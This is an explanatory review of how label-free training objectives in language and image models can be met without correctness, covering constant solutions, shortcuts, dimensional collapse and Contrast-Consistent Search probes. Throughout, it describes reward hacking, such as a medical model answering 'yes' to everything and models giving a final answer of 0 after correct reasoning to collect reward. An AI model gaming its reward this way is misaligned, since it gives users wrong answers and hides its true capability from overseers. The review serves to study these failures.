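# How label-free training objectives can be satisfied without being correct

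## Training without labels and the ways it can be satisfied without being right

Most machine-learning systems learn from examples that come with answers, called labels. A hospital might supply thousands of chest X-rays, each labeled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and an automatic procedure then adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. Label-free training uses the examples without labels and scores something a computer can work out from the model's own outputs, such as whether the model gives the same answer when a question is reworded, or how confident it is. A training goal of this kind is a label-free objective, and one that scores agreement among the outputs is a consistency objective.

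Training a model to give consistent answers is appealing because a model that was always right would do so. Whether a patient has pneumonia, for example, does not depend on how the doctor phrases the question. But consistency does not imply correctness, since a model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong about everything.

### Why labels run out

Labels cost money even when a program does the marking. The program can quickly compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the reference answer, but somebody has to supply a reference for every new problem. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, add that references in expert fields are expensive to produce, and that open-ended work such as creative writing may have several good answers and no reference.

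Paying for more labels does not help with tasks that people cannot judge. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that reliable answers become harder to get from anyone as models reach or pass the level of human specialists. The labels people do give may then be bad. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) showed five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test questions, where guessing gives 50%. A language model steered by a label-free method reached 80%, the same as when it was steered by gold labels, the dataset's reference answers. So label-free training can beat human supervision, at least on a task like this one.

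Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) note in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that training on poor labels can lead models to imitate human mistakes or to produce false claims that people would rate highly.

### From a score to a changed model

Much of this research concerns pretrained language models. These are networks with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that developers have tuned to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Wen and colleagues think a pretrained model already has rich representations of ideas like truthfulness and mathematical correctness. If so, training only has to get the model to apply them. Doing this without labels is called unsupervised elicitation. Some label-free methods leave the model unchanged and train a small classifier, called a probe, on its activations,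 which are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text.

Training adjusts a model's parameters to improve a number, called a loss if lower is better or a reward if higher is better. With a loss, the procedure calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

A language model does not hold a single answer to a question. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, and repeated draws from those probabilities give different answers, some right and some wrong. Each complete answer drawn in this way, reasoning included, is a rollout. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

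$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

On a yes/no question, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of one bit. At 0.9 the entropy is about 0.47 bits, and at certainty it is zero. A model that is 90% sure of "no" has the same entropy as one that is 90% sure of "yes", so we can't tell from entropy alone which of them is right. Yang and colleagues likewise warn that neither entropy nor the probability of the sampled text is a probability of being correct unless somebody has calibrated it or tied it to outside evidence.

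Training on rewards usually means policy-gradient reinforcement learning, where the "policy" is the model's way of choosing what to output. The procedure draws a group of rollouts for one question, gives each a reward, and subtracts the group's average from each reward. It then raises the probability of the rollouts that scored above average and lowers the probability of those that scored below. If two of eight rollouts match the gold label, they earn 1 and the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each of the two right answers has a weight of +0.75 in the parameter update, and each of the six wrong ones has a weight of −0.25. A widely used variant also divides these weights by the group's standard deviation.

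A developer can make this label-free by changing only where the rewards come from. For instance, the developer can reward each rollout for matching the most common answer in its group and leave the rest of the calculation as it was. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) shows that a unanimous group then leaves the model unchanged on that problem, because every reward equals the average. Every rollout gets full reward, whether or not the unanimous answer is correct.

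### Six questions in two wordings

Suppose a model has to answer yes/no questions about six possible findings in an X-ray, with each question worded two ways, such as "Is there a fracture?" and "Does the image show a fracture?" That makes twelve answers and $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ possible answer patterns. The designers have no labels, so they use a consistency objective that gives full marks when both wordings of every question get the same answer. There are $2^6 = 64$ patterns that get full marks, because each of the six questions can be answered yes or no, but only one of them is correct.

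The objective rules out 4,032 patterns, each with at least one wrong answer, but it cannot rank the 64 that remain. Six of them contain one wrong answer, fifteen contain two, twenty contain three, and one has every answer wrong. On average, they have three of the six questions right, the same as random guessing. Extra wordings do not help, since a third version of each question would still leave 64 consistent patterns. Replacing the second wording with the question's negation rules out "yes to everything", but 64 patterns again pass and only one is correct.

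With plain rewordings, "always yes" is among the 64, and Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, ran into it with a real system. MedGemma-4B, a medical model that takes an image and a question, changed its answer under rewording on 14.6% of 158 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. They trained it on the loss

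$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p)\right]$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the model's yes/no probabilities under the two wordings and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution lies from another. The loss is zero when the two are equal, and the correct answer appears nowhere in it. Within one pass through the training data the model was answering "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed, and its accuracy had dropped to chance. (Half of the 158 questions had "yes" as their true answer.) Sadanandan and Behzadan then added a term that penalises a low probability for the correct answer. The share of changed answers fell to 4.4%, and accuracy came out at 82.3%, against 84.2% before any of this training. The repair worked, but it needed labels.

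Always answering "yes" is a constant solution, meaning an output that is the same for every input and still scores well. Other constants can also work, and a model can settle on one while still being able to work out the right answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small language model trained to agree with the majority of its own answers. The model gave 0 as its final answer to both a chemistry problem about sucrose and a physics problem about a spinning wheel, although its reasoning had just reached the correct results, 68.4 grams and a formula for the wheel's top speed. Both responses received the full reward.

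Others of the 64 patterns vary from question to question, but they track something other than the correct answer. For example, a model might say "yes" whenever the finding is common. Rewording the question doesn't change the answer this rule gives, so the rule satisfies the objective. A shortcut is a feature that satisfies the objective but isn't the one the designers wanted. Canavan and colleagues tested for shortcuts using comments from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each comment had a factual rating and a political leaning, and the two were unrelated. Most of the methods they tried, including label-free ones, sorted the comments by political leaning even when the prompt was about factual correctness. They attribute this to salience, meaning how strongly a feature stands out in the model's internal representation.

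The remaining failure, in which training reinforces a confident mistake, requires no such rule. Suppose a model is right on five of the six questions but favors the wrong answer on the sixth, giving "yes" a probability of 0.7 in one wording and 0.6 in the other. An objective that rewards agreement or confidence gives the model no incentive to change that answer. He et al. observed this in a small model that they trained on each of 25 mathematics problems separately, 100 times over, rewarding rollouts to which the model itself gave high probability. In 22 cases, training made the model surer of its top answer without changing whether that answer was correct. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

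### Reward hacking and shortcut learning

Two established terms cover this ground, and they overlap enough to cause confusion. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it stood for stays flat or falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the true reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected proxy reward, the one that the designers actually measure. The pair is hackable if there are two policies with

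$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms of equal worth. If the owner rewards it only for cleaning the attic, cleaning just the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, but less true reward.

The six questions also give a hackable pair of proxy and true reward. The proxy is the number of questions for which the model gives the same answer to both wordings, and the true reward is the number of correct answers out of twelve. Suppose the correct answer is yes for three questions and no for the other three. A model that gets only one wording of one question wrong scores 5 on the proxy and 11 on the true reward. A model that always answers yes scores 6 on both, so consistency training would favor it over the more accurate model.

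This is a hard standard for a proxy to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including random ones, a pair of rewards meets it only if one reward is constant or both rank every policy the same way. A pair can also fail it even if training never moves from the better policy to the worse one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. This definition starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and counts a result as hacking when optimisation leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. MedGemma's fall from 84.2% accuracy to chance meets that condition. A model that began by guessing and ended by always answering "yes" would not, because its accuracy would have been at chance from the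 start.

Shortcut learning comes from a different literature, mostly about training with labels. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests and fail when conditions change. For example, a network that recognises cows by the grass under them does well on most photographs but fails on a cow on a beach. Such a shortcut must at least fit the labels, and grass does because most photographed cows are standing on it. Label-free training doesn't require a rule to fit any labels. In Canavan and colleagues' comments, political leaning had no relation to truth, so training with truth labels would not have rewarded a model for using it.

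Shortcut learning refers to the rule a model has acquired, while reward hacking refers to a divergence between two scores. In label-free training they often occur together, when the model learns a shortcut that raises the reward. They can also occur separately. The cow classifier learned a shortcut without any reward, and a model that only becomes more fixed on a wrong answer raises its reward without using a shortcut feature.

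### What selects among the consistent solutions

If 64 patterns satisfy the objective equally well, the objective cannot explain which of them a model learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline "underspecified" if it could return many predictors with similar error on the training distribution, and treats this as a problem when those predictors behave differently on other data. Geirhos and colleagues give a small example. They trained a simple network to tell stars from moons in images where shape, size and position each gave the answer away, and it learned to use position. A convolutional network, whose design makes position hard to use, could not have learned that shortcut from the same images. They conclude that architecture, training data, loss and optimisation method together determine which solution a model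 learns.

There is some reason to hope that label-free training will select the right pattern. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) searches activations for a direction that is consistent across negations, on the idea that hardly any other feature inside a language model would be logically consistent in the ways truth is. The count of 64 also treats all patterns as equally available, but some are surely more available to a pretrained model than others. Wen and colleagues' label-free training matched training on gold labels on two benchmarks, one of truthfulness and one of mathematical correctness, so it does sometimes select the right pattern.

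It is less clear why a model learns one consistent solution rather than another. Salience and the model's initial preference are two candidates, and the number of training problems is a less obvious third. He and colleagues found that label-free training was stable on 128 problems or fewer and consistently led to reward hacking on 512 or more. Ding attributes the difference to parameters that all the problems share. In a small network, removing a direction that shifted every answer the same way prevented the collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The objective had not changed, so evaluating each method requires asking what else determines which consistent solution a model learns.

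## Image models trained without labels: constant outputs and easy features

Image researchers ran into constant outputs and shortcuts years before anyone trained a language model to agree with its own majority answer. Both problems are easy to see in image models because the output is only a list of numbers and the losses are simple enough to evaluate by hand.

This kind of training produces an encoder, a network $f$ that turns an image into a vector of, say, 128 or 2,048 numbers for other programs to use. To evaluate the vectors, researchers freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its vectors with gold labels, and measure the classifier's accuracy. The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where random guessing has an accuracy of 0.1%.

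### Two views of one image

A program first makes two altered copies, or views, of each image. In the recipe that *VICRegL* (2022) describes, it cuts a rectangle from a random place, rescales it to a fixed size and shifts the colors at random. Two views of a dog look different but usually still show the dog, so the encoder ought to give them similar vectors. The simplest loss for this is the squared distance between the two:

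$$L = \|f(x) - f(x')\|^2$$

An encoder that returns the same vector $c$ for every image achieves the lowest possible value of this loss, $\|c - c\|^2 = 0$.

Networks do find this solution. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, trained one on negative cosine similarity, which is −1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction. The loss quickly reached −1, the vectors stopped varying from image to image, and a classifier trained on them scored 0.1%. (Majority-vote rewards and entropy minimisation admit constant answers too.)

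### Negative examples

Contrastive learning also requires the encoder to tell different images apart. For each view $x$, the loss compares its partner $x^+$, the other view of the same image, with views $x_1^-, \dots, x_m^-$ of $m$ other images, which are the negative examples. The usual loss is InfoNCE, which Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, write for a single $x$ as

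$$L = -\log \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_i^-)/\tau}}$$

All vectors have length one, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much the most similar pairs count. The fraction works like the probability of picking the right partner out of $m+1$ candidates.

With a constant output, every dot product is 1, so all the exponentials are equal and the fraction is $1/(m+1)$. The loss is then $\log(m+1)$, the same as for guessing. With 255 negatives, that is about 5.5, whereas an encoder that gave partners a dot product of 1 and all other pairs a dot product of 0 would have a loss of about 1.0 at $\tau = 0.2$. A constant output therefore no longer gives the lowest loss.

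The drawback of contrastive training is that it needs many negatives. According to Chen and He, SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, needs batches of around 4,096 images to work well, and *IConE* (2026) notes that learning stalls when batches are extremely small.

### Stopping the gradient on one side

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet without negative pairs. Their method, BYOL, trains an "online" network to predict the vector that a "target" network produces for another view of the same image. The target's parameters are a slowly moving average of the online network's. Producing the same vector for every image would satisfy this objective perfectly, but the networks did not collapse to that solution.

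Chen and He looked for the part responsible by building a simpler method, SimSiam, with one encoder for both views and no moving average. A small extra network $h$, the predictor, transforms one view's vector before the comparison. Writing $z_1 = f(x_1)$ and $p_1 = h(z_1)$, and likewise for the second view, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2} D(p_1, \text{stopgrad}(z_2)) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(p_2, \text{stopgrad}(z_1))$$

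where $D$ is negative cosine similarity. The stop-gradient tells the training procedure to treat $z_2$ as a fixed target. It adjusts the parameters to bring $p_1$ closer to $z_2$, but ignores the fact that it could also bring $z_2$ closer to $p_1$. Chen and He then removed or changed one part at a time:

| Version of SimSiam | ImageNet accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 67.7% | Vectors spread out |
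| No stop-gradient | 0.1% | Constant output |
| No predictor | 0.1% | Constant output |
| Random predictor, never trained | 1.5% | Loss stayed high, no collapse |
| No batch normalisation in the small added networks | 34.6% | Poor optimisation, no collapse |

The failure without a predictor follows from the loss formula. One half of the loss pulls $z_1$ towards $z_2$ and the other pulls $z_2$ towards $z_1$. Together they give half the gradient of the plain similarity loss, so the stop-gradient doesn't change the direction of training.

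The moving average turned out to matter less. Grill and colleagues first reported 0.3% accuracy without it, but according to Chen and He, they later got 66.9%, still without it, by raising the predictor's learning rate tenfold.

The constant solution still exists with the stop-gradient. The stop-gradient changes how training updates the encoder but not the value of the loss for any encoder, so a constant encoder with a matching predictor still scores the minimum of −1. Chen and He suggest that SimSiam in effect alternates between two optimisation problems, and theorists are still working on why this avoids collapse. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) studies a simplified linear model in which one force makes each direction of variation grow and another makes it shrink. It finds that directions escape collapse if the ratio of the first force to the second is above 1, and that seven known safeguards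 all change this ratio in the model.

### Scoring the spread directly

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, put the requirement for variety into the loss itself. For a batch of $N$ images with vectors $z_i$ and $z_i'$ of $d$ coordinates each, their loss is a weighted sum of three terms, which *Radial-VCReg* (2026) writes out as

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|z_i - z_i'\|^2, \qquad v = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j \max\!\left(0,\, 1 - \sqrt{\text{Var}(z^j) + \epsilon}\right), \qquad c = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j \neq k} C_{jk}^2$$

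The invariance term $s$ is the distance between views. The variance term $v$ penalises any coordinate whose standard deviation across the batch falls below 1. The covariance term $c$ uses the vectors' covariance matrix $C$ to penalise coordinates that vary together. The loss applies $v$ and $c$ to each view separately.

For a constant output, $s$ is zero because the views match. Every vector equals the batch average, so $C$ contains only zeros and $c$ is also zero. Only the variance term is nonzero. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, as in the published pseudocode, it equals $1 - \sqrt{0.0001} = 0.99$ for each view. Without this term, a constant output would again minimize the loss.

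Suppose an encoder computes a single number with variance 1 and copies it into all 128 coordinates. This satisfies the variance term, but each of the $128 \times 127$ off-diagonal covariances is 1, so $c = 127$. Now suppose instead that every image has a serial number printed in the corner, and the encoder converts each serial number into 128 unrelated random values with variance 1.

| Encoder output | Invariance | Variance, per view | Covariance, per view |
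|---|---|---|---|
| The same vector for every image | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| One varying number copied 128 times | 0 | 0 | 127 |
| A random code for each serial number | 0 | about 0 | about 0 in a large batch |

The serial-number encoder gets a nearly perfect score, although its vectors contain no information about what the pictures show. A term in the objective that rules out constant outputs does not determine which varied outputs the encoder produces.

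### Partial collapse

The encoder that copies one number 128 times is an extreme case of dimensional collapse, in which the vectors vary along only some of the available directions. This can happen even when training uses negative examples, which push vectors apart. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and measured how much its 128-dimensional vectors varied in each direction. In a number of directions, the variation had dropped to practically zero.

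They traced this to two causes, using simple linear networks. Take one direction in a one-layer network, and let $w$ be the weight the network gives it. Let $a$ be the variance between different images in that direction and $b$ the variance that the random alterations introduce (the full analysis weights both by how hard each pair is to tell apart). With these held fixed, training changes the weight at the rate

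$$\frac{dw}{dt} = (a - b)\,w$$

If the alterations change a feature more than it varies between images, $b$ exceeds $a$ and the weight shrinks exponentially towards zero. Designers may want this, as when they shift colors so that the encoder will rely less on color. It becomes a problem when a later task needs the lost feature.

The other cause operates even when the alterations are mild, provided the network has more than one layer. In a two-layer network, a direction's strength in one layer grows at a rate proportional to that strength times the square of its strength in the other layer. If a direction starts at a tenth of another's strength in both layers, it grows a thousand times more slowly, all else being equal. Weak directions therefore stay weak, even though minimizing the loss doesn't require the network to drop them.

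### Shortcuts that survive the defences

An early shortcut appeared in a task that a constant output could not solve. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) gave a network two patches from one photograph and trained it to predict which of eight positions the second occupied relative to the first. A constant guess would be right only about one time in eight. They hoped the network would have to recognise, for instance, a cat's ear and know that ears sit above faces.

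"Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction" (2015) describes a network trained to predict the relative position of two patches from the same image. To block easier solutions, the training setup left a gap of about half a patch between the two, so that the network could not simply match up edges, and moved each patch at random by up to 7 pixels. The network still solved the task another way, by using chromatic aberration, which occurs because a lens focuses different colors slightly differently. In some cameras, the green part of the image comes out a little smaller than the rest. The mismatch points outwards from the center and grows with distance from it, so it shows where in the frame a patch came from. The network could then work out the relative position of two patches from their locations, without recognising anything in them.

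The same cue appeared in a different task in *Representation Learning by Learning to Count* (2017), which compares tiles of an image with a shrunken copy of the whole. Its network could tell the tiles from the copy by their chromatic aberration. Training on gray images two thirds of the time helped but did not fully solve the problem, and removing color altogether made the features worse for other tasks. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) instead blurs the color information and leaves the brightness sharp.

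Contrastive learning has a more general version of this problem, called feature suppression, in which an easy feature that both views share can stop the encoder from learning a harder one. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, demonstrated this with images in which they controlled the competing features. In one experiment, each image contained two handwritten digits, one always 20 pixels wide and the other between 20 and 80. When both were small, a classifier on SimCLR's vectors recognised the 20-pixel digit 98.7% of the time. When the other digit was 80 pixels wide, accuracy on the 20-pixel digit fell to 20.3%, barely above the 16.5% of an untrained network. With a lower temperature, it fell to 39.9% instead. Training with labels kept it at 99.0%.

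In one experiment, researchers added a random number to each image, stored in extra channels alongside red, green and blue. The alterations used to make two views of each image changed the picture but not the number, so both views had the same number. A number of fewer than 15 bits was enough to make encoders trained on small color photographs ignore the picture completely.

Fifteen bits are enough because they allow 32,768 different numbers. In a batch of 1,024 images, any one image shares its number with 0.03 others on average, so the number alone nearly always identifies the right partner, and learning about the picture can hardly lower the loss further. In larger batches, more images would share a number, but each extra bit doubles the batch size required, and 30 bits would require more than a billion images per batch. Chen and colleagues found that the number also suppressed learning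 about the picture in preliminary tests of BYOL, a method that uses no negatives. The number had much less effect on a generative model, which has to reconstruct the picture as well as the number.

An encoder can miss features even when training reaches the lowest possible loss. Robinson and colleagues prove that, if an image's features vary independently and uniformly, then for any given feature there is an encoder that keeps it and another that discards it, and both reach the minimum of InfoNCE in the limit of infinitely many negatives. They also trained 33 encoders on images that varied in color, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to be better at color and worse at shape and texture. Making the negatives harder to tell apart improved shape and texture but worsened color. So the encoder with the lowest loss could easily be the wrong one for recognising shapes.

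### What newer methods have changed

Newer encoders have since replaced the ones these experiments tested. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 6.7 billion parameters, mainly on a curated set of 1.7 billion images, and combined several safeguards against constant outputs. The network learns to match a teacher whose weights are a moving average of its own. A balancing step spreads each batch across many learned categories, and another term in the training objective encourages the vectors to spread out evenly.

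The complete network did not collapse, but part of its output deteriorated. DINOv3 produces one vector for the whole image and one for each small patch. As training went on, accuracy at classifying whole images kept rising, while accuracy at outlining objects, which depends on the patches, began to fall after about 200,000 steps and ended up below its early level. Patches that had nothing to do with each other were getting similar vectors. Siméoni and colleagues repaired this with a term they call Gram anchoring,

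$$L_{\text{Gram}} = \|X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top\|_F^2$$

where the rows of $X_S$ are the current network's patch vectors and those of $X_G$ come from an earlier snapshot. It keeps the similarities between patches close to what they were before the decline. Results improved within 10,000 steps. The repair depended on a good snapshot, though, and the team had tracked the decline with labeled test images.

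*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaces most of these safeguards with one term, SIGReg. It projects a batch of vectors onto many random directions and penalises any projection that does not look like a standard bell curve. A constant output projects to a single point in every direction, so SIGReg penalises it. Encoders trained this way need no negatives, stop-gradient, predictor or teacher, and one large encoder reached 79% on ImageNet. Checking only means and variances would roughly give VICReg.

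In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) show that SIGReg does not reach its bell-shaped target in practice, and that a looser target gives the same ImageNet accuracy in 4.7 times fewer epochs. Encoders can also still collapse. The loss applies to the outputs of a small network after the encoder, and Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *SADL* that the encoder can collapse even when those outputs are well spread. Adding a constraint on the encoder itself cut the share of collapsed runs from 50% to zero over ten random seeds.

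The serial-number encoder would also satisfy SIGReg if its random codes followed a bell curve. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) notes that the term rules out constant outputs at the optimum but doesn't determine how the vectors organise the information they keep. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports a case in graph networks where the vectors varied widely between categories but were constant within each one. The loss was identical to that of a solution that kept the differences within categories.

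Encouragingly, Balestriero and LeCun found in their LeJEPA work that lower loss went with higher accuracy across many training settings, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. Robinson and colleagues had found the opposite for shape and texture. The two findings are compatible because Robinson and colleagues built images with competing features and tested each feature separately, while Balestriero and LeCun used ordinary datasets and tested only recognition of the main object.

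Ordinary photographs still contain easy features, such as traces of how they were compressed or what camera took them. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 encoders and found that many recorded these traces. Under CLIP, an encoder trained on captions, 70.0% of the photos' ten nearest neighbors came from the same kind of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 58.3% under MoCo v3 and 54.1% under DINOv2, both label-free. Label-free encoders were also the least affected when compression settings conflicted with what the image showed.

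The likely reason is the alterations made to images during training. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) trained a network with labels and found that combining random color shifts, blurring and conversion to gray made it much less sensitive to such traces. DINOv2's training uses the same three alterations. Stojnić and colleagues add that the DINO family is still not immune, because two views of one photograph come from the same camera and the trace helps to match them, much as chromatic aberration once helped networks to place patches.

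In these methods, people choose the alterations, and the alterations largely determine which of the varied solutions the encoder learns. Shifting the colors, for example, makes color less reliable for matching views, which is a form of human guidance even though nobody has labeled an image. This guidance helps only with distractions that the designers know about and can change without destroying what they want the encoder to learn. The problem remains open for other distractions, and *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) proposes remedies for it in leukemia diagnosis.

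## Searching a language model's activations for truth

In image training, people decide which differences between two views an encoder should ignore. Researchers looking for truth inside a language model have tried using logic instead, since a statement and its negation can't both be true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Collin Burns, Haotian Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known attempt, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS is meant to recover what a model has learned even when its output is false, as it may be when the model imitates human misconceptions. The method therefore trains a probe on the model's activations and doesn't use its answers.

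### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

CCS turns each question into a contrast pair, two texts that give opposite answers. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes", written $x^+$, and "Are cats mammals? No", written $x^-$. For a film review, the two endings might be "positive" and "negative". A program feeds each text to the model and records one layer's activations at the last word as a vector $\phi(x)$, which can contain several thousand numbers.

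The two vectors differ in an obvious way that has nothing to do with truth, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". CCS removes this difference by subtracting averages:

$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-$$

Here $\mu^+$ is the average vector over all the "Yes" texts and $\mu^-$ is the average over all the "No" texts. This step, called normalisation, also rescales the vectors in practice.

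The probe then assigns each text a probability of being true:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b)$$

The vector $\theta$ holds one weight for each number in the activations, $b$ is a constant, and the function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to lower the following loss, averaged over all questions:

$$L = \underbrace{\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

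The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term is small only when at least one of them is close to 0. To answer a new question, CCS averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ and checks whether the result is above 0.5.

Consider four probes, applied to a question whose correct answer is yes and which happens to mention an animal:

| What the probe tracks | $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
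|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the text is true | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Whether the question mentions an animal | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Nothing, always unsure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Nothing, always "true" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The confidence term excludes the unsure probe, which the consistency term alone would accept. The best constant output is 0.4 for every text, and its loss is $0.2^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.2$, eighty times that of the first two probes. CCS therefore avoids constant solutions, but the truth probe and the animal probe have exactly the same loss. Their losses remain equal on questions where the answer is no or there is no animal, because swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the loss.

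### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models released between 2019 and 2021, including T5, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, all far weaker than today's. The ten datasets covered tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, sorting texts by topic and common-sense reasoning. CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a linear probe trained on gold labels. The models' own answers were adjusted so that each model gave both answers equally often. These averages leave out one model, T0, because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts compared with 6.1 for the models' answers.

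Other results suggest that the probe did more than copy the output. In one test on Amazon reviews, Burns and colleagues arranged the prompt so that the output of a model called DeBERTa would carry little information about the answer. Reading the answer from the output gave 71.6% accuracy, while CCS reached 93.7%.

In the test closest to their original aim, each question had a prefix of absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Two other results weaken this evidence. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual text rather than from imitating falsehoods. The absurd prefix also had little effect on the answers of most of the other models.

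### Any yes/no feature can satisfy the loss

The animal probe is one of very many. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each question $q$. It could be "the question mentions an animal" or the result of a coin toss. Their first theorem states that some probe has optimal loss and gives $h(q)$ as its answer to every question. The proof takes four steps:

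1. Choose the probe with $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$.
2. The consistency term is $[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))]^2 = [h(q) - h(q)]^2 = 0$.
3. Since $h(q)$ is either 0 or 1, one of $h(q)$ and $1 - h(q)$ must be 0. The smaller of the two is therefore 0, and so is the confidence term.
4. Both terms are squares and can't be negative, so a total of 0 is optimal. The probe's answer is the average of $h(q)$ and $1 - (1 - h(q))$, which is $h(q)$.

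The six X-ray questions had 64 consistent answer patterns. Likewise, 1,000 questions have $2^{1000}$ possible rules, or roughly $10^{301}$, and they all get the same, best score.

A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because $\sigma$ doesn't reach either value. The second theorem deals with this, using a slightly corrected loss. The original confidence term looks for probabilities near 0 and ignores those near 1, so Farquhar and colleagues replaced it with

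$$\min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-),\, 1 - p(x^+),\, 1 - p(x^-)\}^2$$

Any probe can be changed to follow any rule $g$ without changing its loss. Where the probe's answer already agrees with $g$, its probabilities stay the same. Where it disagrees, each probability $p$ becomes $1 - p$. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which flips the answer from yes to no. The consistency term is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$ before the change and $(0.1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.01$ after it. The confidence term is 0.01 both times, so the loss stays at 0.02.

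Neither theorem establishes which probe training will find. The probes in the proofs may not be expressible as linear probes, but requiring linearity rules out little on a small dataset. Each GPT-J activation vector has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe has 4,096 weights to fit perhaps a few hundred question pairs. If the vectors are linearly independent before normalisation, the probe can fit almost any labeling of them.

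The outcome therefore depends on things outside the loss, such as the prompt, the optimiser and how salient each feature is. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the most salient feature might be knowledge, but see no theoretical reason to expect it.

### What the probes learned in practice

To find out, they ran five experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022. They repeated many of them on T5 and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version trained to follow instructions. For each prompt, they trained CCS 50 times from different random starting weights. They also tried two standard methods that use only the difference between the vectors in each pair, $\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-)$. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which these differences vary most and splits the questions at zero along that direction. K-means sorts the differences into two clusters.

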